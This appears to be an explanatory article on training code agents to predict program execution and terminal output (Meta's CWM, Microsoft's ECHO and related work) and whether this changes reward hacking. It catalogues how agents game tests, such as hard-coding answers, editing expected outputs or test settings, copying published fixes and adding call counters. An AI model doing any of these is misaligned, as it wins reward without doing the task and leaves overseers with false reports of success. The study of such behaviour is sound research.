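# Training code agents to predict program execution and the results of their actions, and its effect on reward hacking

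## What is prediction training for code agents, and what is exploitation?

A code agent is a language model that works on software by running commands, making edits and reading the results. Developers train such agents largely by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a programming task many times, a program scores each attempt, usually by running tests, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Tests check only some of what a program should do, so an agent can sometimes get a full score without fixing anything, for instance by changing the test instead of the program. Researchers call this reward hacking, or exploitation.

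Some developers also train code models to predict what happens when code runs. In this prediction training, a model learns to predict the values of a program's variables after each line, or the text that a terminal will print after a command. Developers use it to make models better at programming. It is not yet known whether it also makes them less likely to exploit their tests, or only better able to do so.

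### One bug, from complaint to reward

Suppose a Python function, `is_leap(year)`, should return True for leap years but only checks whether the year is divisible by four. A user files a complaint (an "issue") that the function treats 1900 as a leap year. The user is right, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400.

The agent starts with the text of the issue and a copy of the project's files. It can view files, edit them and run commands. The software around the model, which *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the agent harness, passes each command to a terminal in an isolated container and returns the output to the model. The agent opens the function and reads the rule. It opens the tests, which check the years 2023, 2024 and 1900. It runs them, and the check for 1900 fails. It edits the rule, runs the tests again, sees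 all three checks pass and submits. A script then tests the function on 1896, 2000 and 2100, years the agent never saw. If everything passes, the reward is 1; otherwise it is 0.

The checks that the agent could read are visible tests, and the later three are hidden tests. The test harness consists of the files, commands and settings that run the tests and report the result. It is separate from the agent harness, which connects the model to its terminal. The grader is whatever turns the agent's work into a reward, in this case a test harness with hidden tests.

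Developers produce such tasks in bulk from real repairs. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes the pipeline used by the Qwen Team, Alibaba's model developers. The pipeline starts with a pull request (a proposed change to a project) that resolved an issue. It separates the repair from the tests that came with it, returns the project to its broken state, and builds a script whose pass or fail result becomes the reward. The script must fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. This rules out empty tests, but the script can still measure the wrong thing. In one task the team examined, the entire instruction was "do-while loop", but the tests also required support for an unrelated operator. In another, the tests expected a message containing a typo, so a good solution would fail.

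### How the reward changes the model

In reinforcement learning, the model that chooses actions is called the policy, and one complete attempt at a task, including every action and the output it returned, is called a rollout. A common training method for code agents is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which runs the policy several times on the same task and scores each rollout against the others. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research paper on agents that work in a terminal, used 16 rollouts per task.

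Suppose that 4 of 16 rollouts pass the leap-year tests, so the average reward is 0.25. GRPO in its usual form subtracts that average from each rollout's reward and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.43, so each passing rollout gets about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Training then makes the actions in the passing rollouts more likely and those in the failing ones less likely, with a limit on how much a single update can change the policy. If all 16 fail, the rewards are all the same and the group provides no learning signal. This is a practical problem. With an 8-billion-parameter model, Shrivastava and colleagues often found that fewer than 15% of rollouts solved the task.

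Every action in a rollout receives the same number. If one of the four passing rollouts passed because the agent had altered the grader's settings, that edit receives +1.73, the same as a genuine repair, because the grader returned 1 for both and training has no other way to distinguish them.

### The proxy and the goal

The reward is a proxy: it stands in for what the developers wanted, which is a function that is right about leap years. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, write the true objective as $r^{\star}$ and the proxy reward as $\tilde{r}$, and define the gap between them, for a task $x$ and an output $y$, as

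$$\Delta(x,y) = r^{\star}(x,y) - \tilde{r}(x,y).$$

If a correct leap-year function scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0, an honest repair that passes has a gap of zero, and a rollout that passes with the bug still in place has a gap of −1. According to the survey, reward hacking occurs when training shifts probability towards outputs that score high on the proxy but do worse on the true objective. Early in training, the proxy score and true performance tend to rise together. Under stronger optimization, the policy reaches unusual outputs on which the proxy no longer tracks quality. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

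That definition describes a whole course of training. For a single rollout, reward hacking can be defined more simply as obtaining the proxy reward without doing the intended task. *The Verification Horizon* treats it as a special case of the false positive (a wrong solution that passes), in which the agent actively exploits a leak or a weakness. Ordinary false positives come from gaps in the tests and can occur even when the agent is trying to do the task properly.

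### Kinds of exploitation

The leap-year task is small enough to show the main kinds of exploitation next to a correct repair and an honest mistake. The last column assumes that the grader uses its own clean copy of the tests.

| Kind | What the agent does | Visible tests | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct repair | Adds the rules for 100 and 400 | Pass | Pass |
| Honest mistake | Adds the rule for 100, forgets the one for 400 | Pass | Fail on 2000 |
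| Hard-coding | Adds a line that returns False for 1900, keeps the old rule | Pass | Fail on 2100 |
| Overfitting to visible tests | Accepts every fourth year, but only after 1900 | Pass | Fail on 1896 and 2100 |
| Test tampering | Changes the expected answer for 1900 to True | Pass | Fail on 2100 |
| Retrieving a solution | Copies the maintainers' published repair | Pass | Pass |

Test results alone are not enough to tell these rows apart, because the honest mistake produces the same pattern of results as hard-coding, and the copied solution produces the same pattern as the correct repair. A person or another program has to examine the code and how the agent arrived at it.

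Hard-coding is the least disputed kind. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built a benchmark, *EvilGenie*, that makes hard-coding easy. Each of its 154 competitive-programming problems comes as a folder with the problem statement, an empty solution, a file of test cases and a script that runs them, and the agent may edit any of these. They count it as reward hacking when the agent writes the expected answers into its program or has the program read them from the test file.

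Overfitting is harder to define. The overfitted leap-year rule has some structure and would be right for most years that anyone asks about. Gabor and colleagues classify comparable cases separately as "heuristic solutions", such as a program that computes the answer properly for small inputs but returns a fixed answer for all large ones. They call these misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking, because they may be the best effort of an agent that could not solve the problem. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team instead uses "visible-test overfitting" to cover both hard-coded answers and milder cases, such as code that branches on the name of a test file. A rate of overfitting from one source is therefore not comparable with a rate of hard-coding from the other.

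Test tampering means changing the tests or the harness instead of the program. An agent can weaken a check, replace an expected output or mark a failing test to be skipped. It can also alter the settings that control which tests run and how long they may take. In the table, tampering fails because the grader uses clean tests. It works when the grader reuses something the agent has changed.

Researchers also disagree about borderline cases. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts every edit to the test files as hacking, even if the submitted program is correct, but not reading them. Gabor and colleagues make an exception for agents that delete the test files after passing, which they think is probably a habit of cleaning up temporary files learned in training.

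Retrieval differs from other kinds of exploitation because the resulting software is usually fine. In one rollout from the Qwen Team's collection, the agent learned the number of the pull request that had fixed its bug and requested the text of the change. Other agents search the web for the exact title of the issue, or search the project's history for a later version. A programmer at work might reasonably do the same, but in training it counts as exploitation because the task was to find the fix by debugging, and rewarding the policy for looking up answers trains it to do that instead.

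Intent still matters in borderline cases, though nobody can observe it directly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses some test files that require two different outputs for the same input, so no legitimate program can pass. An agent can pass these tests by adding a counter that makes the function return a different output on its second call. Another language model labels each edit, with instructions to treat such a counter as a hack and an ordinary implementation as legitimate, "even if wrong or incomplete".

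An attempt at exploitation can also fail. Gabor and colleagues saw an agent hard-code a handful of answers and still fail the visible tests. So an exploitation rate needs a stated denominator, such as all rollouts or only those that pass. If 10 of 100 rollouts tamper with the tests, 8 of those pass, and 40 rollouts pass in all, then 10% of all rollouts tampered, but 20% of passing rollouts did.

### Three uses of prediction

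A language model that predicts how an action changes an environment is usually called a world model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the text version as a function that takes a state and a possible action and returns a written description of the next state. Here, "code world model" means a language model that predicts program execution or terminal output. The term can also mean a simulator written as a program, which is a separate subject.

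The first use is training on execution traces, which record each line a program runs and the values of its variables after that line. A trace of the faulty function on the input 1900 would show `year = 1900`, then a remainder of 0 after division by four, then the return value True. The model receives the code and learns to produce the trace, as Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model does in *CWM* (2025). This teaches the model what programs do, in addition to what they look like, which it learns from ordinary training on source code.

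Prediction can also be trained while the agent is learning to act. Plain GRPO trains the model only on text it wrote itself, and the terminal's output serves only as context for the next command. Shrivastava and colleagues add an auxiliary loss, a second training objective with a small weight, that trains the policy to predict the output of its own commands. When the agent first runs the leap-year tests, the target would be the actual report of two passes and a failure for 1900. Even a failed rollout supplies many such targets.

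The remaining use of prediction comes at run time, after training. A predictive guard forecasts an action's results before the action runs, and may block it or send it back for revision. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents one for agents that operate computers. In the leap-year task, a guard might warn that changing the expected answer for 1900 would make the test pass without fixing the bug. However, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that giving forecasts more influence over an agent's decisions did not consistently improve safety.

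Trace training and the auxiliary loss change the model's weights, and only these two are prediction training. A guard can wrap a policy that has had neither. If the guard stops an agent from editing tests, that is evidence about the guard, but it doesn't show how training on traces would have affected the agent's own choices.

### Capability and propensity

A model's capabilities are what it is able to do, and its propensities are what it tends to do when it can. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability more precisely, as something the model would usually succeed at if it tried. A model can have a capability without the propensity to use it, as when an agent is able to rewrite a test file but never does.

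Prediction is a capability. A policy that forecasts terminal output well can predict equally well that adding the rules for years divisible by 100 and 400 or changing the expected answer will make the leap-year tests pass. Which edit it makes depends on what training has led it to pursue.

Research in other areas gives some reason to treat capability and propensity separately. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that systems with similar capabilities can perform differently, in predictable ways, because their propensities differ. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents under pressure choose harmful tools, found that general capability was largely decoupled from safety propensity. Neither result concerns prediction training, so they don't rule out an effect on exploitation, but they make it unsafe to assume one. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assesses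 the propensities of Meta's model, but for honesty, specifically whether the model's statements contradict what it has learned, rather than for cheating on tests.

Any effect of prediction training on exploitation therefore has to be demonstrated. The most direct test would be to train two copies of a model that differ only in the prediction objective, give both the same tasks with exploitable graders, and count the exploits, adjusting for any difference in ability. No published study appears to have done this, so conclusions for now rely mostly on indirect evidence and argument.

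## How are models trained to predict program execution?

Training on execution traces works much like ordinary language-model training. The model learns to predict the next token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) from everything before it. The difference is that the text records what a program did when it ran. Take a function with four lines in its body:

```python
def grow(start, n):
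    total = start
    for k in range(n):
        total = total + 2 * k
    return total
```

Running `grow(5, 3)` takes nine steps. Throughout, `start` stays at 5 and `n` at 3.

| Step | State before | Line | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no `total` or `k` yet | `total = start` | total = 5 |
| 2 | total = 5 | `for k in range(n):` | total = 5, k = 0 |
| 3 | total = 5, k = 0 | `total = total + 2 * k` | total = 5, k = 0 |
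| 4 | total = 5, k = 0 | `for k in range(n):` | total = 5, k = 1 |
| 5 | total = 5, k = 1 | `total = total + 2 * k` | total = 7, k = 1 |
| 6 | total = 7, k = 1 | `for k in range(n):` | total = 7, k = 2 |
| 7 | total = 7, k = 2 | `total = total + 2 * k` | total = 11, k = 2 |
| 8 | total = 11, k = 2 | `for k in range(n):` | no change, the loop ends |
| 9 | total = 11, k = 2 | `return total` | returns 11 |

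In the training text, each state appears only once, because the state after one line is also the state before the next. The format in Meta's *CWM* also replaces unchanged values with an ellipsis. The text begins with the source code and a marker for the starting point, and the model learns to predict the executed lines and the values that follow. To predict the lines, it has to follow the program's control flow. After step 8, for instance, it has to predict `return total` because the loop has ended.

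The training loss for a text of tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$ is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, and $m_t$ is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for tokens that the developers have masked. Masked tokens still serve as context, but the model gets no training signal for predicting them. During this training the preceding text always comes from the real run. When the model later generates a trace by itself, it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes.

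Meta's traces record local variables but not global variables or external side effects. If a function overwrote a test file, its trace would not show the changed file. A model can learn about such changes only from other data, including records of agents working in a terminal.

### The data behind CWM

Meta's researchers introduced this data in a middle stage of training. They first trained CWM on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code, then on another 5 trillion, 30% of which were traces and agent records. They then fine-tuned the model and trained it with reinforcement learning.

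The largest set of traces covers more than 120 million Python functions from online sources. The team generated inputs for these functions by prompting another language model and by fuzzing (automatically producing many varied inputs). Functions taken out of their projects tend to be simple, so the team also ran the test suites of more than 21,000 software repositories and recorded how the code executed during the tests. They included some older versions of the same projects, which brought the total to about 70,000 commits (saved versions of a project). A smaller set of traces came from correct and incorrect solutions to programming contest problems.

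The team also had a language model, Qwen3-32B, rewrite many of the traces as step-by-step explanations in English. An explanation can skip the repetitive part of a loop or mention what a step is for, and it looks more like the reasoning a model writes when solving a problem. The team discarded explanations that ended in the wrong output and kept about 75 million. This check would have missed an error in the middle of an explanation that ended in the right output.

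The other main source was 3 million agent trajectories, recorded while two existing language models worked on tasks from 3,150 repositories. In 45% of the trajectories, the agent had to repair code that the team had deliberately broken, for instance by swapping two variables or removing a return statement. The other 55% started from real issues. The team kept trajectories whether or not the agent succeeded, since the aim was to teach the model how these environments behave.

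CWM learned to predict both the agent's commands and the environment's replies in each trajectory, though the team masked a random half of the replies from the loss because they were not very diverse. This data therefore teaches a model to imitate agents as well as to predict what their commands do, and any benefit from it could come from either the imitation or the prediction.

### What each kind of data improved

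To separate the effects, the researchers trained 8-billion-parameter models on different data mixtures and ran three tests. Two come from CruxEval, a benchmark of short Python functions where a model predicts the output from the input, or an input from the output. The third is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues for an agent to resolve. All figures are percentages.

| Data in the middle stage | Output prediction | Input prediction | SWE-bench Verified |
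|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three sets | 45.4 | 44.1 | 14.6 |
| Pull requests | 44.6 | 45.8 | 18.6 |
| Pull requests and traces | 73.9 | 51.5 | 18.4 |
| Pull requests, traces and agent trajectories | 74.5 | 54.8 | 22.1 |

Training on execution traces raised output prediction scores by 29 points but did not improve the repair of real software. The score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 18.6% to 18.4%, a difference of one issue out of 500. Training on agent trajectories added 3.7 points on SWE-bench Verified but improved output prediction only slightly.

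This is the clearest evidence in *CWM* on the effect of trace training, but it is limited. The small models were fine-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show whether traces give an agent a better starting point for reinforcement learning. *CWM* also adds the datasets in a fixed order and never tests agent trajectories without traces, so it is unclear whether the trajectories would have helped as much alone.

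On the short traces of CruxEval functions, 96.9% of the full-size model's predicted states matched the real ones exactly. Before reinforcement learning, the model predicted CruxEval outputs more accurately by writing a full trace (87.3%) than by reasoning in ordinary language (83.3%). After reinforcement learning, reasoning in language was more accurate (94.3%, compared with 87.7% for full traces), although it used more than twice as many tokens.

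### Reinforcement learning after prediction

CWM's last training stage used a variant of GRPO on software repair, programming contests and mathematics. Unlike ECHO, this stage no longer trained the model to predict the environment's outputs in its rollouts.

For software repair, a patch that passes all the hidden tests earns a reward of 1. If it fails, the grader compares it with the maintainers' patch and gives 0 if the similarity is above 0.5 and −1 otherwise. This rewards the model for finding the right place in the code even when it can't yet write a working repair. The grader compares only failing patches, so a patch that passes by exploiting a weakness in the tests gets 1 even if it barely resembles a real repair.

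At first, the model failed nearly half of the 12,600 repair tasks on every one of at least 32 attempts. For these tasks, the researchers put the hidden test into the prompt as a hint, which raised the success rate from 0% to about 30%, and they removed the hints later in training. The hint tells the model exactly what behaviour to produce, but it also reveals the expected answers, so the test no longer protects against hard-coding. Some of the rise to 30% could therefore come from code written to fit the test, though it's impossible to tell how much from the success rate alone.

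### Earlier work and its extensions

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) describes several predecessors of CWM. CodeExecutor, from 2023, trained on line-by-line variable values from a large set of automatically altered programs. TRACED, from 2024, combined source code with simplified versions of the values that variables took. SemCoder, also from 2024, used natural-language explanations, which according to Fu and colleagues covered a function's overall behaviour, the effect of each statement and the relation between inputs and outputs. In *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand* (Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025), models wrote long and accurate traces but improved little at writing code. Rahmani also cites work in which training on traces of human-written functions made models worse. CWM's flat result on SWE-bench Verified is consistent with these findings.

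CWM's traces are all in Python. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) extends the method to 14 languages by changing the programs instead of the interpreter. A language model adds 15 to 25 print statements to each program to record its state at chosen points, and running the program produces the trace. This yields 1.3 million pairs of programs and traces. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) trains models to predict the next state after a debugger command, such as stepping into a function or running to a breakpoint, so a model doesn't always have to go through every line.

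### Models that simulate their own code

A model that can predict what a program prints could check its own solutions without running them, which would be useful where running code is slow or impossible. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on programming contests. They first fine-tuned models on execution traces rewritten as natural language, about 80 million for general Python functions and 115,000 for contest solutions. They then used reinforcement learning on output prediction, in which the model received a program and an input, reasoned about the run, and earned +1 for predicting the exact output or −1 for anything else.

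The fine-tuning alone raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 48.5% to 75.5% on CruxEval's output task. The full training also improved a model's predictions about programs it had written itself. The released version of CWM correctly predicted the output of its own solutions to contest problems from CodeContests 57.7% of the time, and 80.2% after training on both output prediction and problem solving.

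The reinforcement learning examples used only correct solutions, so a model could earn the reward by predicting the program's intended output without following what the code does. The evaluation also included incorrect solutions, which makes the 80.2% more convincing than a score on correct programs alone. But a single average doesn't show how well the model predicts the output of faulty code, the case that matters most for finding bugs.

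Maimon and colleagues used the predictions in two ways. In the first, the model writes several solutions, predicts what each will print on the visible tests, and submits the one with the most predicted passes. This improved results by several percentage points over a single attempt. In the second, the model writes one solution, predicts its output on each visible test, and then either submits it or writes a new version, up to a limit of ten. The model makes its predictions in a separate prompt that doesn't contain the expected output, so it can't copy the answer.

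CWM with further reinforcement learning on contests solved 60.8% of the CodeContests problems without simulation. The version that simulated and fixed its own code solved 63.2%, and it solved 65.3% when real test results replaced its predictions. On a second benchmark, the figures were 61.0%, 62.3% and 63.8%. Predicted feedback gave about half the benefit of real feedback. The gain is small, and the simulating model also had more attempts at each problem, averaging 3.3 turns.

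The training was necessary for the procedure to help. Maimon and colleagues put the released CWM and Qwen3-32B through the same procedure without the training, and both did worse than when they answered directly. Qwen3-32B's score fell by 10.6 points on CodeContests and 20.1 points on the other benchmark. The models mispredicted the outputs and did not use the feedback.

On CodeContests, simulation raised the share of solutions that passed the visible tests by 7.8 points, from 74.7% to 82.5%, but raised the share that passed the hidden tests by only 2.4 points. The training and extra turns mostly helped the model pass the tests it could see. Honest but incomplete repairs would produce the same pattern, so this is not evidence that the model exploited the tests, but it is a reason to use hidden tests to measure the effect of simulation.

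### Where CWM loses track

Rahmani examined CWM's mistakes in more detail. On CruxEval, CWM predicted 85.0% of outputs correctly and 14.2% incorrectly, and it gave no prediction for the other 0.8% because the trace exceeded the limit of 8,000 tokens. Long loops use many tokens because CWM writes out the state after every line, so on HumanEval, another benchmark of short functions, truncated traces (4.1%) were almost as common as wrong predictions (4.5%).

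Strings (text) made up 46% of the outputs in CruxEval but 73% of the failures. To check whether the structure of the programs caused the failures, Rahmani nested simple functions inside one another. With non-string types, CWM got every case right at a depth of five, though there were only ten cases for each type. For strings, he used only functions that CWM got right at least 90% of the time on their own, but accuracy was 75% at a depth of two and 25% at a depth of five. If the errors had accumulated independently, the average single-function accuracy of 95.3% would imply about 79% at a depth of five.

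Rahmani attributes the weakness to tokenization, the division of a model's input into tokens. The separator `-.` is a single token on its own, but inside the text `a-.-.b` the same characters fall into different tokens, so the separator's token doesn't appear in the text the model has to split. The examples fit this explanation, but he didn't test it by training a model with a different tokenizer, so it remains a hypothesis. The weakness could matter for code agents, because test reports and terminal output are also text.

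On long runs, CWM mostly fails for a different reason, which is that it loses its place in the program. Rahmani had it follow programs that repeatedly rearrange the values of five variables, and its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. In most failures, CWM wrote down the wrong next line of the program, and every state after that was wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step and left only the states to predict, accuracy was still 90% after 128 steps. So CWM can apply a long series of changes to a state if something else keeps track of its place in the program. For an agent, the terminal partly does this, since it returns real output after every command.

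### Predictions about real repositories

The functions in these tests are short and mostly self-contained. *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs* (Bogomolov and Zharov, 2026) used 435 test runs from the repositories in SWE-bench Verified, some from before the bug was fixed and some from after. Each of 12 models received the test and the code it executes, and predicted whether the test would pass, how long it would take and how much memory it would need.

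Most models tended to predict that tests would pass. CWM identified only 21% of the failing tests, and 64% of its failure predictions were correct. Qwen3-30B, a model of similar size without CWM's trace training, identified 2.5%. GPT-5.5 did best, identifying 73.5%, compared with 23.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4, so scores on this task may improve quickly.

CWM did worse than Qwen3-30B on almost everything else. Its time predictions were off by a factor of about 65 on average, partly because it answered zero milliseconds in 247 cases, with a note that it couldn't calculate the time. Its memory predictions were off by a factor of about ten. These errors are less surprising given that CWM's traces contain the values of variables but no measurements of time or memory. CWM may also have been at a disadvantage because the prompts could contain up to 500,000 characters of code, which is around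 the limit of what it can process at once. Bogomolov and Zharov conclude that CWM's skill at code generation and reasoning doesn't carry over to reasoning about software more broadly.

Predicting test outcomes matters most for reward hacking, because an agent that expects its repair to fail has a reason to revise it before submitting, or to look for another way to pass the tests. On these figures, CWM would miss about four in five failures.

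### When the rules change

A model can predict a program's output correctly because it follows the rules of the language, or because the program resembles others whose results it has seen. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, separated these two explanations by changing the rules. They gave 11 models programs in a small C-like language and a formal definition of what each symbol does. In one condition, the definitions swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that `+` meant subtraction and `<` meant greater than. In another, they replaced the operators with unfamiliar symbols from an ancient script, whose meanings the models could get only from the definitions.

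A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason predicted the final state of 95% of human-written programs correctly under the normal rules. Its accuracy fell to 77% with newly defined, unfamiliar symbols, and to 3% when familiar operators were swapped, so that their definitions contradicted what the model had learned. The same swap reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 100% to 79%.

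Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, with 99% accuracy under normal rules and 98% under swapped ones. On automatically generated programs, which had a median length of 794 lines, its accuracy fell from 69% under normal rules to 39% under swapped ones. When Thimmaiah and colleagues asked for a complete trace, including the rule that applied at each step, no model got more than 35% right, even on the simplest programs. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may score higher.

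CWM was not among the 11 models, and whether trace training reduces this reliance on familiar meanings remains untested. Traces of ordinary Python give a model little practice with unfamiliar meanings, because the operators in them nearly always do what programmers expect. The same difficulty can arise in a tampered test harness. If someone has rewritten `assert_equal` to accept any two values, a model that relies on the name will predict that the test fails when the values differ, but the test will pass.

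## How are agents trained to predict the results of their own commands?

CWM learned from traces and trajectories that Meta's researchers had recorded in advance. During reinforcement learning, an agent produces similar data itself. Each time it runs a command, the terminal returns the real result, which depends on the current state of the project's files. If someone has rewritten `assert_equal`, the agent sees the effect when it runs the tests. ECHO, the method from Microsoft Research, trains the model to predict these results while it learns to act.

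### One rollout, two losses

An ECHO rollout lasts up to 16 turns. After each command, the agent receives the printed output and an exit code (a number showing whether the command succeeded). The finished rollout is a single text in which the agent's writing alternates with terminal output.

The training program runs the model over this text once, in what programmers call a forward pass. At every position, the pass yields the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For the tokens the agent wrote, ECHO computes the usual GRPO loss. For the tokens the terminal printed, it computes the cross-entropy, which is the same next-token loss that developers use for execution traces. It then adds the two:

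$$L_{\text{ECHO}} = L_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda L_{\text{env}}, \qquad L_{\text{env}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where the sum runs over the terminal's output tokens, $N$ is the number of tokens that the agent received from its environment, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the prediction loss, normally 0.05.

Suppose the agent runs the leap-year tests and the terminal prints three tokens, which the model had given probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Their losses are the negative logarithms of these probabilities, 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30. ECHO multiplies the mean loss, 1.03, by 0.05 and adds the result, about 0.05, to the GRPO loss. Training then makes all three tokens more likely in that context, and the third token, which had the lowest probability, contributes most to the change.

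The prediction loss trains the model only to predict terminal output, but Shrivastava and colleagues expect it to improve the model's choice of commands too, because both losses change the same weights. To predict what the terminal will print, the model has to keep track of things it can't see directly, such as which files exist and which earlier command failed. That information should also help it choose its next command.

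Failed rollouts also supply prediction targets, as do rollouts in which the agent tampers with a test. The model therefore learns to predict the terminal's output after tampering as well as after a repair.

ECHO excludes from its prediction loss the warnings that the harness adds when the agent formats a command badly. These warnings follow fixed rules, and the model memorised them within about 60 training steps. Real command output is harder to predict because it contains file names, error messages and numbers that vary from task to task. The loss on this output levelled off at 0.05 to 0.10 per token, so the weighted prediction term shrank to 0.005 or less with no change to the weight.

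Shrivastava and colleagues tried seven weights from 0.001 to 0.2 and found that 0.01 to 0.05 worked best. Smaller weights had little reliable effect, while larger ones interfered with learning the tasks, and at 0.2 some runs collapsed. The paper's main text gives 0.05 for all reported experiments, but an appendix lists 0.02 for the model that had already learned from expert demonstrations.

### What ECHO improved

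Shrivastava and colleagues trained three starting models with GRPO alone and with ECHO, using the same tasks and training recipe. They used 8,770 terminal tasks, keeping only those that GPT-5 had solved at least once in 16 attempts, and trained for 500 steps. One starting model was a version of Qwen3-8B that other developers had fine-tuned on about 15,000 demonstrations from a stronger model. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed, first for GRPO and then for ECHO.

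| Starting model | 100 held-out tasks of the training type | 71 tasks from other sources | OpenThoughts-TBLite | TerminalBench-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9 → 63.7 | 16.2 → 18.9 | 9.5 → 11.4 | 2.70 → 5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B with demonstrations | 63.5 → 73.1 | 18.8 → 22.7 | 11.6 → 12.9 | 7.64 → 7.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3 → 65.0 | 17.9 → 19.8 | 9.8 → 15.1 | 5.17 → 10.79 |

TerminalBench-2.0 is a public benchmark of 89 difficult terminal tasks, and TBLite is an easier set in the same style. The TerminalBench-2.0 column gives pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, estimated from five attempts at each task. ECHO roughly doubled this score for two of the three models, but the number of successes was small. Out of 445 attempts, Qwen3-8B went from 12 successes to 23, Qwen3-14B went from 23 to 48, and the model with demonstrations gained one.

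Each TerminalBench-2.0 score has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so chance could explain Qwen3-8B's 2.5-point gain but is less likely to explain Qwen3-14B's 5.6-point gain. The overall result is more convincing because ECHO also did better on all three other test sets with every starting model. The best model still failed about nine in ten attempts on TerminalBench-2.0, and these results don't show how much the method would help a much stronger agent.

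ECHO also replaced some of the benefit of expert demonstrations. On the three easier test sets, plain Qwen3-8B trained with ECHO matched the model that had learned from demonstrations before training with GRPO (63.7% and 63.5% on the held-out tasks, for example). On TerminalBench-2.0, ECHO made up half of the advantage from demonstrations. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach familiarity with terminals as well as strategy, such as what to try first and when to stop, and that an agent can learn the familiarity from its own commands.

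Part of the gain from ECHO may come from fewer timeouts. With ECHO, the share of Qwen3-8B's TerminalBench-2.0 attempts that ran out of time fell from 19.8% to 9.0%. But for Qwen3-14B, which improved most on that benchmark, the share rose slightly, from 40.7% to 43.1%, so fewer timeouts can't explain that model's improvement.

All these figures count attempts that passed the tests. They show that prediction training helped agents get the reward, but Shrivastava and colleagues don't separate honest solutions from exploits, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from each.

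### Better prediction on another agent's work

An agent might predict its own terminal output well only because it keeps running the same few commands. To check this, Shrivastava and colleagues measured how well the trained models predicted the terminal output in 2,168 rollouts they generated with a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

On tasks of the same type as the training tasks, ECHO reduced Qwen3-8B's loss per token from 0.29 to 0.07, equivalent to raising the typical probability of the correct token from about 75% to 93%. The improvement was smaller on less familiar tasks. Loss fell from 0.46 to 0.32 on the set from other sources and from 0.35 to 0.25 on TBLite. Results for Qwen3-14B followed the same pattern.

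GRPO alone raised the pass rate on the held-out tasks from 34.2% to 54.9% but barely changed the prediction loss, so an agent can get much better at passing tests without getting better at predicting terminal output. ECHO improved both, but this comparison doesn't show that the better predictions caused the higher pass rates.

### Continuing without a grader

The prediction loss needs no grader, so it might improve an agent on tasks that have no tests. Shrivastava and colleagues took their strongest 8-billion-parameter ECHO model, removed the GRPO loss and trained it for 100 more steps on prediction alone. The agent still attempted tasks and saw the terminal's output, but it wasn't told whether its attempts succeeded.

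The pass rate rose by 3.8 points on held-out tasks of the same type as the training tasks and by 5.2 points on the set from other sources. It rose by 10.0 points on PyTerm, a set of tasks about writing Python scripts, where the model had started at about 11%. It fell by 3.9 points on TBLite.

The researchers kept only rollouts in which every command was well formed, except on tasks of the training type, where they didn't apply this filter. On harder tasks the agent often wrote malformed commands and got stuck in unproductive loops, and a model trained on those rollouts mostly learns to predict its own failures. The filter is a weak form of supervision, though it doesn't depend on whether the agent solved the task.

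Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that performance on TBLite got worse because its terminal output has less to do with what the agent should do next. When a Python script fails, the error message often points to the faulty line. Many TBLite tasks depend on configuration files and running processes, which the terminal doesn't show unless the agent checks them. They didn't test this explanation.

The figures probably overstate the gains somewhat, because they are the best change for each set, and the paper describes using separate tasks for training and evaluation only for PyTerm. With 100 test tasks, the margin of error is also around 2.5 points. The PyTerm gain is large enough that these problems cast less doubt on it than on the others.

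Training without a grader can't reward an agent for fooling one. However, the model in this experiment had already trained with a grader and could have kept any reward hacking it learned then. The experiment measured only pass rates, so it doesn't show whether reward hacking became more or less common.

### Other ways to use the same data

Several other groups have trained agents on the results of their own actions, mostly outside programming. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents PaW, which changes how the prediction loss treats unpredictable text. *ENVRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also trains the model to work out which action led from one observation to the next. *TAPO* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) alternates between training the model to act and training it to predict. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based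 Agents* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents RWML, which rewards the model when its prediction is close enough to what happened.

| Method | What the model predicts | How training scores the prediction | Weight and timing | Where the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECHO | Terminal output | Cross-entropy on each token | Constant weight of 0.05 during reinforcement learning | Terminal tasks |
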